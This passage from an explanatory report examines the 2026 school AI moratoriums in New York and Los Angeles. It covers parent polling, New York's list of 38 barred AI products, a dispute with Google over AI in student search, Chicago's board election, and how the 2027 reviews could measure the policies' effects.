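Parents also had little say when schools first adopted AI. Bellwether's report *Agency in the Algorithm*, which drew on interviews with researchers, parent advocates and district leaders, concluded that most parents have had no meaningful part in decisions about AI at school. In New York, parents still can't easily find out which AI tools their children use. Teachers can look up approved tools on a district website that requires a staff login, but the district tells families to ask the principal.

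### Whether the campaigners speak for most parents

Nicki Petrossi, a mother who co-founded the Tech-Safe Learning Coalition, told Axios that "you won't find a parent who's not concerned about this". But Altavena (2026) argued in *‘Very hysterical’* that a quieter majority of parents may accept some screen time and some AI in schools.

Both sides have polls to cite. Petrossi (2025) presented her own survey on her podcast, in *What Parents Really Think About Tech in Schools*. The National Parents Union hired the polling firm Echelon Insights to survey a nationally representative sample, with a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points. The Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, commissioned a third poll, which Terry (2026) covered in *Parents Across Party Lines Want AI Banned From Classrooms*.

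| Poll | Parents | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Parents Union | 1,527 with children in public schools, May–June 2026 | Their school's use of computers and tablets | 74% "about the right amount", 17% "too much" |
| National Parents Union | The same | A daily screen-time limit set by the school | 75% want one |
| National Parents Union | The same | "Teaching students to use AI effectively" | 63% say it should be a focus next year |
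| Institute for Family Studies, in Terry | 2,000 with school-age children, before the 2026–27 school year | Students' use of AI at school | 56% want schools to block it fully; another quarter want less |
| Petrossi | More than 1,500, published July 2025 | Their own children's use of AI at school | 91% do not want it |

Petrossi's survey is the weakest evidence. Her announcement that "over 1,500 parents spoke up" suggests that the parents volunteered, and followers of a podcast about the dangers of screens are unlikely to be typical parents.

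The other two polls could both be right, although their results on AI seem to contradict each other. If both are right about the same population, at least 19% of parents want schools to block students' use of AI and also to teach students to use it well, because 56% and 63% add up to 119%. A parent may want AI kept away from a seven-year-old and taught to a 17-year-old, and neither result separates younger students from older ones.

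The wording probably matters as well. The National Parents Union's pollsters asked parents how important it was for the school to focus on each of several things in the coming year. Academic support and news of their child's progress got 95% each, and teaching AI came near the bottom of the list. The group presented these figures under the heading "teach AI, don't ban it", but a question about priorities can't show how many parents would oppose a ban.

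Parents are less worried about computers than the campaigners are. Three-quarters thought their own school's use was about right, and only 1% wanted no screen time for learning. Prothero (2026) pointed out in *Parents Don’t Hate Ed Tech. They Just Want More Balanced Use* that about three-quarters wanted a daily limit, and most of them named one to three hours. Limits are popular, but both cities chose much stricter ones for elementary students than most parents asked for.

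Teachers and administrators seem to think parents are angrier about school technology than they are. Education Week (2026) surveyed 596 educators in February and March, and 61% said most parents feel there is too much technology in schools. Only 17% of parents said this of their own child's school. Parents may judge schools in general more harshly than their own child's, which would explain part of the gap. Educators and school boards also hear more from parents who complain than from those who are content.

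In the NPR/Ipsos poll that Axios cited, 55% of teachers said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and more than half said their school had given them no guidance on how to handle it.

Republican and Democratic parents have similar views on AI. In the National Parents Union poll, 81% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats wanted the law to require a parent's permission before a child uses a chatbot. No more than 14% of parents in any racial group said federal rules on AI go too far. Slightly more parents said AI was having a mostly positive effect on their child than a mostly negative one, so not every parent shares Petrossi's alarm.

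Most parents therefore probably share the campaigners' wish for tighter control of AI, but not their objections to classroom computers. None of the three polls included students, and all were national, so they don't show what parents in New York or Los Angeles thought.

### New York's 38 products

The mayor did not name the products whose AI the city was switching off. Chalkbeat obtained the list after more than a month of requests and published it on 23 October. *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (Chalkbeat, 2026) reported that the list included widely used reading and mathematics curriculums, tests, and a chatbot the education department had built. Several companies insisted their products did not contain the kind of AI the policy prohibits, and did not know why they were on the list. A handful had already switched off their AI features and received permission to continue.

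Part of the confusion comes from the technology. The policy covers only generative AI, which Victor Lee of Stanford told Klein is hard to separate from older kinds of AI. For example, the feature that suggests the next word as a student types used to rely on simpler software, but in some products it now uses generative AI. A company can make such a change in a routine update. At the July panel meeting, an official admitted that the department did not ask vendors whether they could add AI later. In September, Chancellor Kamar Samuels acknowledged that schools might have more AI tools than the 38 and said companies must tell the city when they add any.

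Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow the policy. Michael Mulgrew, president of the teachers' union, replied that the city should "start at the source" instead of leaving schools to work out afterwards whether their software complied. Mulgrew has the better argument, because a teacher can't tell what kind of model produces a hint on a student's screen. The department now checks new purchases against the policy and bars schools from accepting free software from vendors, but neither measure catches an update to a program a school already owns.

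Clancy told Klein that it was "a lazy argument" to say schools can't ban AI because it is in everything, and predicted that restrictions would make companies remove the worst features. Companies switched off their AI to stay in New York's schools, which supports her prediction. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, also thought districts could turn off the most problematic parts, but she preferred rules set by schools or communities to a single rule for a huge district.

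In October, officials made the first exception to New York's device ban, which is separate from the AI moratorium, according to Zimmerman (2026), in *NYC's classroom device ban already has its first exception*. The ban on individual screens through second grade had threatened online tutoring for hundreds of struggling readers by human tutors from the City University of New York. The Stanford tutoring review rated human tutoring as highly effective, so the ban had nearly ended one of the better-supported uses of screens.

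Cheating will be the hardest part to police. New York treats AI use on an assignment like plagiarism, with penalties from a meeting with parents to suspension, but teachers told Gould that it is hard to prove. Samuels promised clearer ways to detect it and asked parents to help at home. The block on school devices may reduce AI use more than it first appears, although many of the students affected can switch to a phone. In a survey of mothers reported by Education Week (2026), 43% said their child used AI for school, and 30% said it was on a school-issued device. If both percentages refer to all the mothers, about seven in ten of the children who used AI for schoolwork did so on a school device at least some of the time.

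### The standoff with Google

Clancy's prediction has not come true for Google. The company refused to remove AI from students' search tools, and New York and Los Angeles each found their own way to turn the features off. These methods may work only until January, when Google plans to end Search access for schools that prohibit AI tools in the software on their devices.

On 3 December Samuels said, "We are saying to big tech, we will not budge on our ..." (Zimmer, 2026, *Can your child still access Google AI on school devices?*). The city is considering other search engines but has set no date for a decision. Zimmer wrote that a switch would be difficult because schools rely heavily on Google Classroom.

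Losing New York would take away a large part of a small vendor's business, but it would barely affect Google's revenue. Google also already supplies much of the other software that schools use every day. The dispute could still hurt the company if other districts joined in. Chicago public school families protested outside its office there on 11 November. If New York gave way, children as young as third grade would see AI-generated answers whenever they searched on a school device, during a moratorium meant to prevent that.

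### Chicago and other districts

Chicago looked like the next large district to act. Sequeira reported in September that about half the candidates for its school board had signed a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium on generative AI in classrooms. On 3 November, voters elected the whole 21-member board for the first time.

Jessica Biggs won the presidency, a defeat for the Chicago Teachers Union (Kelleher, *Chicago School Board Election Results*, 2026). Groups that favor school choice and oppose the union's influence supported most of the apparent winners (Chalkbeat, *Chicago just voted for its first elected school board*, 2026). These results don't indicate how the board will vote on AI, because parents on the left and the right have both campaigned for limits. Half the candidates signed the pledge, but the share of winners who signed could be much higher or lower. The new members take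 their seats in January (WTTW News, *Meet the 21 Members of Chicago's First-Ever Fully Elected Board of Education*, 2026). Until then, Chicago keeps a policy that allows AI within limits and offers courses on how it works.

Some smaller districts had acted before New York. Katy, outside Houston, restricted generative AI through sixth grade, and Haddonfield, New Jersey, barred it through second grade. Sequeira found that districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington had also blocked or limited tools such as ChatGPT, though some still allowed approved products under a teacher's supervision. These cases show that the idea was already spreading, but they are not evidence that other districts were copying the two cities.

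Most large districts had done much less. Mills Rodrigo looked at roughly the 25 largest before term began and found that they mainly listed forbidden uses and taught students about AI, but had no clear rules on when students could use it. He expected many to wait to see how the two moratoriums went, since both cities had reversed their earlier blocks on ChatGPT.

Federal advice to school districts is inconsistent. President Trump signed an order in 2025 to bring AI into schools, and a senior education official recently urged schools to judge technology by its educational value instead of by minutes of use. But in May the surgeon general's office recommended limiting students' screen time. Klein counted seven states, some led by Republicans and some by Democrats, that had passed laws this year on school devices and digital tools.

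### What the 2027 reviews can learn

New York's Technology in Schools Coalition is due to report in April 2027. In late November the district said on its website that it was still forming the group, which left about five months for the work. The mayor has promised that any decision to extend or change the policy will be "driven by the results".

Citywide test scores will be of almost no use for measuring the effect of the limits. Suppose some of the blocked software had raised its users' scores by 0.07 standard deviations a year, roughly the gain in the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, and one student in ten had used it. Removing it would lower the city's average by 0.007 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a percentile point for a student in the middle. Ordinary year-to-year changes would hide a drop that small. Students in grades 3 to 8 also take the state tests in the spring, too late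 for a report in April.

A better method would compare schools that had used AI heavily with schools that had used it little, as researchers did with phones in Florida. The city would need to know how much AI each school used, and officials have admitted that they have little hard data on this, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). The city could ask the companies for last year's usage records, which they probably have. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether the moratorium or the screen-time limits had affected a school's scores, because the two began at the same time and schools that used a lot of AI probably used a lot of other software too.

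The state tests may change. *New York just ditched paper state tests* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that the state had just finished moving its exams onto computers when it received a request to let the city return to paper in grades 3 to 8. If even part of paper's advantage in reading experiments carried over to the state tests, returning to paper could affect scores far more than removing AI plausibly would.

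The high school pilots are the best chance to learn something, because some students will use the tools while others in the same grades do not. But the district was still writing its evaluation plan in late November, and it has not said it will choose schools at random or test students without the software.

Los Angeles has described even less. While its committee works on recommendations, officials have spoken of reviewing how schools use AI and what safeguards they need, but not of measuring learning. The old rule allows a rough comparison. Only students aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools, so younger students lost no permitted use when the block began. Researchers could check whether scores changed differently for older and younger students. They would have to allow for the new screen-time limits, which start at different times for different grades, and would need records of how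 many teenagers had used the approved tools.
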